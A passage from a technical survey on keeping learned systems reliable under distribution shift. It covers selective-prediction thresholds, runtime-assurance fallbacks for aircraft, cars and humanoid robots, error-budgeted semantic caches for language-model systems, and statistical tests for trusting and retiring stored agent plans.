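The guarantee covers each known regime separately. If new inputs are exchangeable with that regime's calibration examples, the error rate among answered inputs is within the target, with 90% confidence. Saeed and colleagues say that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often the system exceeded its target error rate of 10%. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on nine shifted datasets, with three training runs each.

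| Rule | Answered, 0.6B | Tests over target, 0.6B | Answered, 4B | Tests over target, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, one threshold | 43.4% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 5 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV's risk estimate, strictest threshold for all inputs | 32.8% | 3 of 27 | 52.7% | 2 of 27 |

Sorting inputs into known and unknown contributed little, because the threshold for unknown inputs was often no stricter than the ordinary one. The simplest rule, applying the stricter of the two thresholds to every input, exceeded the target least often. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and want others to confirm it. SHIFT-JEV never exceeded a 5% target, but only because it refused nearly every shifted input.

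The distance test also missed a harmful shift, in which the researchers removed the correct option from the list so that every possible answer was wrong. The test classified none of the altered questions as unknown, because the embedding covers only the text of the question, which had not changed. The system still answered about 60% of these inputs.

A stricter threshold doesn't always make the remaining answers safer. On one dataset of customer requests, switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm cut the share of inputs the small model answered from 14% to 5%, but the share of test streams that exceeded the error target rose from 20% to 38%, compared with a simpler version that kept one threshold. On two other datasets, even the most confident 5% of the small model's decisions were wrong 30–60% of the time, so no usable confidence threshold could have met the target.

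### Checking the action instead of the input

A system can check the policy's proposed action before carrying it out. Control engineers call this runtime assurance, and it also works when the controller is a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Because the check depended on the aircraft's path, it worked regardless of why the pilot had stopped flying.

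The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001), is a common form of runtime assurance. An advanced controller, which may be a learned policy, normally runs the system. A decision module checks its commands and switches to a simpler, verified baseline controller when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the baseline controller only has to maintain or recover safety.

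The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still prevent a failure. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as those from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. It also describes a common safety margin, based on how far the state can change before the next check.

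For a car whose fallback is to brake, the condition is roughly

distance to the wall > v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, including the wait for the next check, and a is the deceleration. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres. The learned policy can take any action as long as the car keeps at least this much room, whether or not the scenery resembles the training data.

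The check still relies on sensors and on a model of the car. If the camera misses the wall, the decision module will approve a command that leads to a crash. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from that model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore asks developers to report a safety mechanism's maximum delay and the sensors it depends on. The check also covers only the hazards written into it, so a car can pass the braking test and still take the wrong road.

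### When an output is easier to verify

Checking an output can be much easier than classifying an input if someone can define an acceptable output without finding the best one. To check two proposed factors of a large number, for example, a computer only has to multiply them, whether or not the number resembles earlier ones. Similarly, the braking check doesn't have to plan a route. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying such a mechanism doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. A failure predictor, by contrast, may need new validation whenever developers retrain the policy.

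An output check can also avoid the earlier two-worlds problem, because it adds information about which outputs are right. In factoring, for example, the check rejects proposed factors that don't multiply to the required number, even if the input looks familiar. This works only while the stated requirement is still correct. There is no comparable check for a photograph labelled "cat", since verifying the label takes another classifier or a person, either of which can be wrong.

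Sharma (2026), in *AI-Driven, Timing-Aware Power Optimization*, proposes this division of work for chip design. A learned model would rank changes that might reduce a chip's power use, and established analysis tools would decide whether to accept them. The test is deterministic, so the same change always gets the same verdict:

- The system tries each change in a separate copy of the design.
- It then runs fresh timing, electrical and physical checks on the surviving changes.
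- It keeps them only if every constraint passes and the power saving exceeds a set minimum. Otherwise it restores the original design.

A change has to pass each constraint individually, so a better average can't hide a newly broken connection. The acceptance test allows faults that the design already had, as long as they don't get worse, so a design that passes isn't necessarily ready to manufacture. The checks are slow, so the model is useful mainly for choosing which changes to test first. A poor ranking would waste computing time but would not by itself put a bad change into the design. Sharma reports no results from a trained model.

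### The fallback's own regime and deadline

A fallback can also run in conditions it wasn't validated for. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 8. Stopping from 20 m/s would then take 60 metres, but a decision module set for dry roads would still switch to the fallback only 35 metres from the wall. The car would hit the wall at about 14 m/s, even though the module switched as designed.

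One remedy is to have several fallbacks and check during operation whether each will work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) calculates the states from which each fallback can recover under current conditions. Its method accepts the policy's next action only if at least one fallback could recover from the state that follows. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the baseline controller is safe, so the baseline can also be a neural network. In their simulations of groups of F-16s, the system prevented collisions even when the controllers gave unsafe commands.

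Another approach is to certify only the fallback and calculate how long it will remain available. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, do this by computing a region around a recovery path, called a tube. From any state inside the tube, the recovery controller brings the robot back towards the path at a guaranteed rate:

distance after t seconds ≤ e^(−γt) × distance at the switch

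With γ at 0.5 per second, for example, at most 14% of the original distance remains after four seconds. The system predicts when the learned policy will leave the tube and switches to the recovery controller before then. The policy needs no certificate, but the guarantee depends on a good enough model of the recovery controller. Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, and it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line at the limits of the car's grip.

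A safe state can also be temporary. In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in control after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural network, so each return is a new decision about reuse.

### Three ways to finish a flip

A humanoid robot that loses control during a flip has well under a second to respond. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave such a robot two fallback policies in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*. One stops the flip and tries to land the robot on its feet, while the other lets the robot fall but protects its head and hands. They trained both from states in which the flip policy might hand over control.

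Learned predictors estimate, 50 times a second, the chance that the flip policy and the landing policy can each avoid a fall over the next second. The robot continues the flip if the flip policy's chance exceeds 20%, tries to land if the landing policy's chance exceeds 87%, and otherwise uses the protective fall. It can't return to an abandoned flip, but it can switch from a failing landing to the protective fall.

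In simulation, all three policies succeeded at the disturbance level used in training. At four times that level, the robot completed only 15% of its flips, but the landing policy still left it upright in 62% of runs and the protective fall kept its head off the ground in 96%. The manoeuvre therefore became unrecoverable long before the protective fall stopped working. The next table shows results from a larger simulated test with mixed disturbances.

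| Available fallbacks | Flips completed | Falls | Head hit the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Landing only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Both | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

Which version is best depends on how harmful head impacts are relative to falls. Compared with the landing policy alone, having both fallbacks prevents 3.4 head impacts per 100 attempts but adds 18.7 falls. If all falls are otherwise equally harmful, using both is worthwhile only when hitting the head adds more than 5.5 times the harm of a fall. This calculation probably understates the benefit, because the landing policy's failed attempts end in harder falls.

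Every version with a fallback also interrupted some flips that would have succeeded. The 2.5-point drop in completed flips is about 4% of the successes, although Ju and colleagues had set the threshold to interrupt at most 1% of stable runs. A lower threshold would interrupt fewer flips but leave less time for the landing. In simulation, the predictor gave 0.42 seconds of warning on average, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 seconds for versions of an earlier method.

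On a real robot, the predictor correctly classified all 13 side flips in one test, including the five that failed. But when the researchers triggered the fallbacks by hand, the landing policy succeeded in only 17 of 19 trials and the protective fall in 12 of 16. The protective fall is the robot's last resort, and its four failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 48% at 95% confidence.

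### Choosing a recovery from the camera image

Most robots have more time than that, but still need a suitable recovery. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) uses an OOD detector to choose one for a four-legged robot that navigates by camera. The detector scores how far the policy's internal representation of an image lies from its usual range, and a second method produces a heatmap of the parts of the image that raised the score. If the unfamiliar part is on the left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise it retraces its recent movements. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks a person for help.

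InFeR and a version that chose its recovery at random each ran 20 trials on each type of problem. When obstacles suddenly appeared nearby, InFeR succeeded in 17 trials and the random version in 11. When clutter trapped the robot, InFeR escaped in 15 trials and the random version in 11, a difference that could be due to chance. InFeR's escapes took 7.3 seconds on average, compared with 12.1 for the random version.

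These recoveries have limits. False signals in the heatmap sometimes steered the robot back into the clutter it was meant to leave. Retracing a route works only if the way back is still clear, which it may not be in a crowd. When the camera images went black, no movement could help, and the robot correctly asked for assistance after five seconds. A walking robot can usually stand still for that long. A car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres in that time, so the warning may come too late for the driver to help.

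## Reusing cached answers, plans and skills in language-model systems

When a language-model system does not reuse a stored answer, it can usually call the model again. This costs money and takes a few seconds, so operators mostly have to decide how many wrong answers they will accept in exchange for fewer calls. A semantic cache such as GPTCache returns the answer stored for the most similar earlier query if the similarity reaches a threshold. Otherwise it calls the model and stores the new answer.

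*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPTCache and several commercial caches, including ones for Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud, apply the same threshold to every query.

### Why one threshold is not enough

A similarity threshold low enough to accept a reworded question may also accept a different question. Cui and colleagues list pairs of search queries that a human reviewer judged to need the same answer. One pair, "best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight", had a similarity of only 0.890. If "best workout plan for weight gain" were at least that similar to the first query, any threshold that accepted the rewording would also accept it, even though it needs different advice.

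Schroeder and colleagues tested 45,000 classification prompts and found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily, and that the best threshold varied widely from one stored entry to another.

A fixed threshold also tends to become less safe as the cache fills, because each new entry is another one that a later query could closely match even though its answer is wrong for that query. By the end of a stream of 150,000 web searches, even a threshold of 0.99 had produced wrong answers to 1.7% of all queries, and the error rates of the fixed thresholds were still rising.

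### A separate curve for each stored answer

vCache, the system that Schroeder and colleagues built, learns how similar a query has to be for each stored answer separately. Whenever it calls the model, it compares the new answer with the stored one it could have used. It then records the similarity and whether the two answers matched. For short answers it compares the text, and for longer ones it asks a language model whether they are equivalent.

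From these records it fits an S-shaped curve for each entry:

chance that reuse is correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(s − t)))

Here s is the similarity of the new query, t is the similarity at which reuse is correct half the time, and g sets how steeply the curve rises. For an entry with t = 0.90 and g = 50, reuse would be correct 92.4% of the time at a similarity of 0.95 and 98.2% at 0.98.

The operator sets an error budget, δ. If p is the chance that reuse is correct and q is the chance that vCache calls the model anyway, a wrong answer has probability (1 − q) × (1 − p). Keeping this at or below δ requires

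q ≥ 1 − δ / (1 − p)

With an error limit of 2%, vCache has to call the model for about 74% of queries at a similarity of 0.95. At 0.98 it can always reuse the cached answer, because the chance of an error is already below 2%. vCache makes each decision with a random draw, so some queries that look safe to answer from the cache still go to the model and produce new records.

With only a few records, the estimate of t could easily be too low, so vCache uses a pessimistic value from the upper end of its confidence range. In the example, suppose there is 99% confidence that t is at most 0.93. At a similarity of 0.98, the chance that reuse is correct is then at least 0.99 × 92.4%, or 91.5%, and vCache must call the model about three times in four. It tries several confidence levels and uses the one that requires the fewest calls. As records accumulate, the range narrows and reuse becomes more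 common.

Schroeder and colleagues prove that this keeps the chance of a wrong answer within the budget for every query if queries are independent draws from one distribution and the S-shaped curve is the right shape for each entry. They support the assumption about the curve's shape with plots for the two entries with the most records (42 and 33) and a curve pooled over all entries. Most entries have too few records to check their shape individually. The proof allows for uncertainty in both t and g, but the tested version allows for it only in t.

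The table shows results on prompts from LmArena, a site where people compare chatbots.

| Rule | Setting | Answered from the cache | Wrong answers, as a share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% |
| One fixed threshold | 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% |
| One learned threshold | 2% budget | 14% | 1.3% |
| Curve per entry, no allowance for uncertainty | none | 68% | 2.1% |
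| vCache | 2% budget | 41% | 0.5% |
| vCache | 5% budget | 54% | 2.0% |

With a 2% error limit, vCache reused slightly more answers than the 0.99 threshold and made a fifth as many errors. But because vCache is pessimistic, it answered only 54% of queries from the cache at an error rate of about 2%, while the plain curves answered 68%. The advantage of vCache is that the operator can choose an error limit in advance instead of discovering the error rate afterwards.

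*MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) keeps vCache's decision rule but changes the similarity measure, learning to divide each prompt into segments and compare several embeddings. This added little when Cui and colleagues tested it on web searches with a 1% budget. MVR-cache answered 3.17% of queries from the cache, compared with 3.01% for vCache in the same code.

### Spending one budget across all queries

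vCache needs at least four records for an entry before it reuses that entry's answer. On three streams of queries in random order, between 33% and 64% of its decisions involved entries with fewer than four. Cui and colleagues found that it used only 12% to 55% of its error budget on these streams, and built a cache called Surplus to use more of it.

Surplus shares evidence between entries. When the model confirms that a stored answer is also right for a reworded query, Surplus puts the two queries in the same cluster, where each can use the other's records. If a cluster has too few records, Surplus uses an estimate from similar clusters. It then gives every query a risk score, a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the stored answer is wrong for that query.

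It also applies the budget to the whole stream instead of to each query. Suppose the budget for 1,000 queries is 1%, or ten errors. Half the queries have a 0.1% risk of error and half have a 1.3% risk. vCache's rule allows reuse for only 77% of the riskier half, because each query must individually stay within 1%. Answering all 1,000 from the cache would produce about seven errors, within the budget of ten. But a person who asks a riskier question would no longer have a 1% limit on their own chance of a wrong answer.

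Surplus sorts queries into 48 levels of risk and permits reuse from the lowest level up to a cutoff. Every 100 decisions, it estimates how many errors each possible cutoff would cause, adds a margin for uncertainty, and chooses a cutoff that keeps the total below 75% of the budget. It can add at most three levels at a time but can withdraw permission from any number at once.

The estimates could still be wrong, so Surplus audits a random 20% of the queries it would have answered from the cache. It sends them to the model instead and checks whether the stored answers were right. Since it serves four such queries for every one it audits, ten wrong answers among the audits suggest about 40 among the answers it served. Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any order of queries, including one that changes over time. It is imprecise when errors are few. If 50 of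 these queries had wrong stored answers, the estimate of how many wrong answers were served would typically be off by about 14.

Surplus keeps an error ledger that compares the errors so far with the budget earned so far. The ledger uses the higher of two error estimates, one from audits and one from the risk levels, and tightens the cutoff if errors exceed the budget. Surplus also records the queries for which it refuses reuse, because the model's answers show whether reuse would have been correct. Removing either the ledger or these records left the error rate within budget, but removing both raised it to 1.23 times the budget when conditions changed.

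The proof covers only the audit estimate, and the only evidence that Surplus as a whole will stay within its budget is experimental.

### Results on five streams

Cui and colleagues tested the caches on five streams with error-rate limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for 15 combinations. Three streams contained chat prompts, classification prompts and web searches in random order. The other two changed over time, with one presenting the classification prompts class by class and the other mixing several datasets. A cache passed a combination only if its error rate stayed within the limit in every run.

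| Rule | Combinations passed | Worst error rate, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 9 of 15 | 10.3 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.98 | 9 of 15 | 8.0 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 10 of 15 | 5.2 |
| Threshold set on the first 10% of the stream | 12 of 15 | 18.0 |
| vCache | 14 of 15 | 1.4 |
| Surplus | 15 of 15 | 0.84 |

The fixed thresholds failed because they do not depend on the budget. A threshold of 0.97 was far too loose for chat prompts, where the cache answered 66% of them, and nearly useless for the mixed stream, where it answered only 0.3%.

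When classes arrived in order, the threshold set on the first 10% of the stream ended at 11 to 13 times a 1% budget. Its worst run across all three budgets reached 18 times the budget. vCache failed once, also on the sorted classes, at the 2% budget. Sorted queries are not independent draws from one distribution, so vCache's proof doesn't apply to them.

On the streams in random order, Surplus answered 40% more queries from the cache than vCache did. On the sorted classes with a 1% budget, however, vCache answered more from the cache (38.9%, compared with 36.4% for Surplus). Both stayed within the budget.

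The tests on changing streams are also fairly mild. The sorted stream includes classification prompts that Cui and colleagues had used to choose Surplus's settings. More importantly, the correct answer to each query stayed the same throughout, so the streams test whether a cache can cope with a new mix of queries, but not whether it can cope with facts that change after it has stored an answer.

### What an error budget limits

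These budgets limit wrong answers as a share of all queries, so the error rate among reused answers can be much higher, as in Shah's test. The next table shows the average error rates that Cui and colleagues measured at a 1% budget, divided by the share of queries answered from the cache.

| Stream | vCache: answered from cache | vCache: wrong among those | Surplus: answered from cache | Surplus: wrong among those |
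|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 16.4% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 2.0% |
| Classification | 17.4% | 2.9% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Sorted classes | 38.9% | 1.0% | 36.4% | 1.8% |
| Mixed datasets | 7.6% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

On web searches, about one in ten of the answers Surplus reused was wrong, although it used only two-thirds of its budget. An operator who cares about the people receiving reused answers would have to apply the limit to those answers instead.

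The budget δ also limits only how often the cache disagrees with the model, so if the model is wrong with probability e, the cached system can be wrong with probability up to e + δ. For example, if the model errs on 10% of queries and the cache has a 1% budget, up to 11% of the system's answers could be wrong.

The vCache-style test in *Many Steps into One*, where 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong, is an extreme case of this. Five small open models answered questions that require several linked facts, and their accuracy without a cache ranged from 7.6% to 37.9%. With the pessimistic bound in place, overall accuracy was almost the same as without a cache, which is what vCache is designed to ensure. Without the bound, reuse rose to about 85% of queries and accuracy fell below that of the models alone, from 37.9% to 30.9% for the best one.

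The researchers wrote their own version of vCache and used a smaller embedding model than Schroeder and colleagues did, so their reuse rates may not hold in other setups. The high error rate among reused answers depends much less on those choices. Any cache that closely matches a model will repeat the model's mistakes, so a more accurate model would reduce the errors among reused answers.

Deciding whether two long answers agree requires a judge, and the choice of judge can matter more than the budget. With a 1% budget, Surplus answered 25.5% of the chat prompts from the cache under the benchmark's own labels, 8.5% to 8.8% when the language model Qwen3-8B judged the matches, and 4.8% when the larger Qwen3.8-27B did. Surplus stayed within its budget each time, as measured by the judge in use. On web searches, human reviewers were stricter than the benchmark's labels, so the true error rates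 there are probably higher than reported.

### Checking what a stored answer depends on

All of these caches compare queries and learn from experience how reliable the comparison is. *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the stored answer's requirements with the facts of the new request. Suppose a customer-service system has stored the answer "Your refund is on its way", which is appropriate only if the customer has permission to ask about the order and the refund went through. Another customer may ask in exactly the same words after their refund has failed.

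Their system, SafeCache, uses similarity only to find a candidate. Fixed rules then extract two lists, one of conditions that the stored answer requires and one of facts in the new request and its context. The rules cover five categories:

- states, such as permissions, dates and the results of tool calls
- the person, account or item concerned
- the kind of response needed, which may be an answer, a request for confirmation or a refusal
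- whether information is public or private
- other facts stated in the context

SafeCache scores how well the new request supports each requirement and averages the mismatches. An average can hide a decisive conflict, because if four of five requirements match perfectly and the fifth doesn't match at all, the average mismatch is 0.2, the same as when all five have a mismatch of 0.2. SafeCache therefore separately checks for explicit contradictions, such as a tool call that succeeded before and has now failed, and blocks direct reuse if it finds one.

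SafeCache also measures uncertainty by comparing the best match for each requirement with the second best. In clear cases, it reuses the stored answer directly. In borderline cases, it gives both requests, their contexts and the stored answer to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It generates a new answer if the model's output indicates any doubt about reuse, or if it has reached the limit on such checks.

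The test used 3,225 pairs of a stored answer and a new request, and reuse was valid for 1,667 of them. In the table, the target is the maximum share of invalid reuse that SafeCache's settings could produce on calibration data.

| Rule | Valid reuse, as a share of all pairs | Invalid, as a share of reused answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.70 | 43.4% | 21.2% |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 39.7% | 10.4% |
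| Similarity of at least 0.99 | 38.5% | 0.8% |
| SafeCache, target 0%, fewest checks by the language model | 36.4% | 0.18% |
| SafeCache, target 2.5% | 40.9% | 0.42% |

SafeCache did better than every threshold, but only slightly better than the strictest one. Pan and colleagues label the 0.99 threshold "vCache", although it leaves out vCache's learned curves and random calls to the model. The test also favors this threshold, because roughly three-quarters of the valid pairs had a similarity of 0.99 or more, so it still accepted most of them. Real users reword their questions more than these pairs do, as the search for workout plans shows.

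Removing the contradiction check from one version of SafeCache cut the share of answers it reused correctly from 40.2% to 31.9% and raised its share of invalid reuse from 0.37% to 0.94%. The check is crude, because about a third of the cases it flagged were valid. The language model later approved roughly half of those valid cases.

With its error target set to zero, SafeCache still reused one invalid answer in each of nine tests out of 20. The target applies to the calibration data and doesn't guarantee anything about later requests. The language model approved all nine of these answers, out of 50 invalid candidates it received (18%). Direct reuse produced no errors in that setting.

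### When nobody recorded the condition

If SafeCache extracts no conditions from the stored answer or the new request, it treats the mismatch as complete and does not reuse the answer. This rule protects against empty records but not against incomplete ones, which are more dangerous.

SafeCache checks for support for each stored requirement, so an extra fact in a new request doesn't increase the mismatch. For example, a stored dinner plan might contain peanuts, with a record stating that it serves four people and takes 30 minutes. If a new user asks for a 30-minute dinner for four and mentions a peanut allergy, both recorded requirements match. The system could then reuse the plan directly, unless one of the contradiction rules covers allergies. The language model might catch the problem, but it reviews only the cases that the earlier checks classify as borderline.

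Pan and colleagues limit their claims to changes that the five categories can express, and their test pairs contain those kinds of changes. The low error rates therefore show how well SafeCache compares conditions that its rules can recognise, but not how often real answers depend on something outside those rules.

An operator could refuse reuse whenever the new request contains a fact with no counterpart in the record. This would catch the allergy but also reject requests that mention a birthday or the weather. Shah's stricter checks suggest how much reuse such a rule could block. When Pan and colleagues adapted them to this test, the checks permitted only 67 reuses in 13,911 trials, and two of those were invalid.

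### Trusting a stored plan or skill

An agent's stored plan or skill replaces several steps of reasoning, so the fallback of working the answer out again is less reliable than it is for a simple question. In *Many Steps into One*, Qwen3-8B answered 63% of questions correctly when they required two linked facts, 31% with three and 19% with four. A stored procedure that somebody has checked can be more accurate than this fallback. In tests where some facts changed, adding such procedures raised the model's accuracy from 37.9% to 64.8% and reduced the number of calls.

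Let r be the chance that the stored plan gives the right answer, a the chance that fresh reasoning does, m the number of steps that fresh reasoning takes, and L the cost of an error measured in steps. Reuse takes one step, so by the earlier rule for a fallible fallback it is cheaper when

r > a − (m − 1) / L

Suppose fresh reasoning is right 38% of the time and takes three steps, and an error counts as much as 20 extra steps (L = 20). A plan is then worth reusing when its probability of being right, r, is above 28%. An operator who needs correct answers would want a much higher threshold, and would therefore set a larger L or a separate minimum for r.

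Many agent systems use a new skill before testing it. ExpeL, a system that stores lessons from an agent's past attempts, starts each lesson with a score of two, adds or subtracts a point for each vote, and deletes the lesson when its score reaches zero. *Many Steps into One* instead runs a new plan in shadow mode, where the agent works out its answer as usual and the system checks what the plan would have produced.

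Suppose a plan has to be right more than 50% of the time, and a good one is right 90% of the time. A simple version of the test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The system accepts the plan when the score reaches 20. Six successes in a row are enough, and each failure takes about three more successes to offset. If a plan is right exactly half the time, the average multiplier is 1, so its expected score stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

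The required success rate depends on the accuracy of fresh reasoning, which the operator can only estimate. Using an estimate can cause the test to exceed its 5% limit. In one calculation, the chance of trusting a plan at the break-even point rose to 34% with an estimate from 20 runs, and was still 8% with an estimate from 1,000 runs. The researchers' full method avoids the estimate by comparing the plan and fresh reasoning on the same questions.

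When notified of changes to the facts, the full method trusted fewer than one plan below the break-even point per stream of 200,000 queries, while rules that count votes trusted between 111 and 595. However, the method needs a reliable way to check answers. When the checker was wrong 20% of the time, plans needed 3.7 times as many checks before they were trusted. Rarely used plans may never get enough checks. One plan needed 33 checked answers, which would take more than seven months for a task that comes up once a week.

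A success rate reflects failures caused by conditions that nobody wrote down, as long as those conditions occur during the checks. But because the rate is an average, a dinner-planning skill could pass and still fail for every user with a peanut allergy. To prevent that, someone has to notice what those failures have in common and add the allergy to the skill's conditions.

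## Checking reuse after it has begun and withdrawing it

A stored plan can pass every check and later become wrong because a price, rule or source document has changed. Users may keep sending the same requests, so a test on the inputs can miss the change, as it did with Shah's edited documents. Permission to reuse a plan therefore has to be able to lapse, whether after a fixed time, when someone reports a change, or when the plan's recent results get worse.

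A time limit is easy to apply, but it can remove reliable items just because they are seldom used. Some agent memories lower an item's confidence with every query. *Many Steps into One* works through a case where confidence falls by 0.1% per query and the system removes an item once its confidence is below 0.85. A perfectly reliable item that serves 1% of queries would last about four uses on average, because the system removes it after 163 queries in a row that don't use it. Reports of changes are more precise, but somebody has to send them. The remaining option is to keep measuring errors.

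### Tracking errors with labels

The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas works when the right answers become available after the policy has acted, either immediately or in later batches:

1. Use the holdout sample to compute an upper limit on the policy's original error rate.
2. As new labelled cases arrive, compute a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerated increase.

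The earlier policy made 30 errors in 1,000 holdout cases, so its original error rate is at most about 4.3%, at 97.5% confidence. If the operator tolerates an increase of two percentage points, the alarm sounds only when the data show that the new rate is above 6.3%.

Ordinary confidence limits don't work for the second step, because the operator checks the results repeatedly. Separate weekly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a stated probability. If steps 1 and 2 each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, and even if conditions keep changing, as long as the cases are independent and the loss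 has a maximum.

The guarantee doesn't limit how long detection takes, and averaging over the whole deployment can slow detection down. Suppose the policy errs on 3% of its first 10,000 inputs and on 20% after that. The average error rate takes about 2,400 more inputs to reach 6.3%, and the policy makes about 480 errors on them. To detect such changes sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any test does. With so many tests, a false alarm is likely eventually, so operators judge this version by its average time to a false alarm and its average delay in detecting a real change.

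### Estimating errors when labels are missing

In credit scoring or medical diagnosis, the right answer may arrive too late to be useful. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method by training a second model to estimate the policy's error on each input. These estimates can be poor as long as they tend to be higher for inputs with larger errors. The system uses labelled cases to set two cutoffs, one for what counts as a high error and one for the estimate at which it flags an input. It then tracks the share of inputs it flags.

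Suppose 10% of the original cases have high errors, the system flags 72% of those, and a fifth of its flags are wrong. It then flags 9% of inputs, 7.2% correctly and 1.8% wrongly. If high errors rise to 20% of cases, and the system still flags 72% of them and wrongly flags 1.8% of inputs, it flags 16.2% in total. The system raises an alarm when the flagged share exceeds the original 10% high-error rate by more than the tolerance plus a margin for uncertainty.

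The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that, averaged over the deployment, the share of inputs that the system flags despite a low error never rises above its original level. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

They tested the flags on four datasets, covering house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. For each test they removed much of the training data for one subgroup, trained the policy, and then gradually added that subgroup back. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the policy's errors, but it flagged between 40% and 90% of the high errors. False flags almost always made up less than a quarter of all flags, though they reached 40% in some tests. This design suits the method because the new errors come from a subgroup that the second model can learn to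 recognise.

The assumption doesn't protect against missed errors. If a concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, the share of inputs flagged stays the same. Fewer of the flagged inputs now have low errors, so the assumption still holds, but the policy fails without triggering the alarm.

Later work without labels has the same limit. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions on old and new data. This comparison was more sensitive to changes in model behaviour than comparing the data directly. Some work from 2026 goes back to checking a sample of answers. B-PAC uses these checks to certify one threshold for routing all queries, while *Many Steps into One* tests each stored plan separately.

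### A stored plan from trial to retirement

Each plan in *Many Steps into One* goes through the same stages:

1. **Formation.** The model works out an answer, a checker confirms it, and the system stores the derivation as a candidate.
2. **Shadow mode.** On a random share of queries, the system checks both the candidate's answer and the model's fresh one.
3. **Certification.** The system trusts the candidate once it passes the comparison with fresh reasoning described earlier.
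4. **Use.** The plan answers in one step, and the system goes on checking a random share of its answers.
5. **Retirement.** The system withdraws the plan when those checks indicate a change or when someone reports one. A new candidate then starts in shadow mode.

The checks have to be random, because labels that came only from user complaints would overrepresent failures and make the calculation invalid.

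Evidence gathered before a change may not apply afterwards, so the system restarts a candidate plan's test whenever it is notified of a change. Each restart gives a bad plan another chance to pass by luck, so the system permits a smaller risk of this on each attempt. If the total permitted risk is 5%, the first test gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many tests follow.

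This limits the chance of trusting a plan that isn't worth using. The limit holds after every change only if the notices cover all relevant changes, including changes in how well the model reasons from scratch. It doesn't cover a plan that becomes outdated after the system has trusted it, which requires a change detector.

### Why counting votes is a poor change detector

Many agent memories keep a score like ExpeL's, in which a success and a failure count equally. If the score has a maximum, its distance below that maximum rises by 1 after a failure, falls by 1 after a success, and never goes below zero. The system retires the item when this distance reaches a threshold. This rule is a form of CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a change-detection method that Page published in 1954.

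Weighting successes and failures equally works badly when a change makes only some answers wrong. Suppose a plan's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. Each failure adds 1 to the distance and each success subtracts 1, so the distance changes by 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per check on average. It therefore tends to fall back to zero, and the system retires the plan only after an unusual run of failures.

Better weights come from asking how much more likely each result is if the plan is stale:

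- A failure is 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 times as likely, and ln 5 ≈ 1.61.
- A success is 0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 0.79 times as likely, and ln 0.79 ≈ −0.236.

For independent results, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Since 1.61 / 0.236 ≈ 6.8, one failure should count for about as much as seven successes. With weights of +7 for a failure and −1 for a success, the score falls on average by 0.6 per check while the plan is healthy and rises by 1.0 per check once it is stale.

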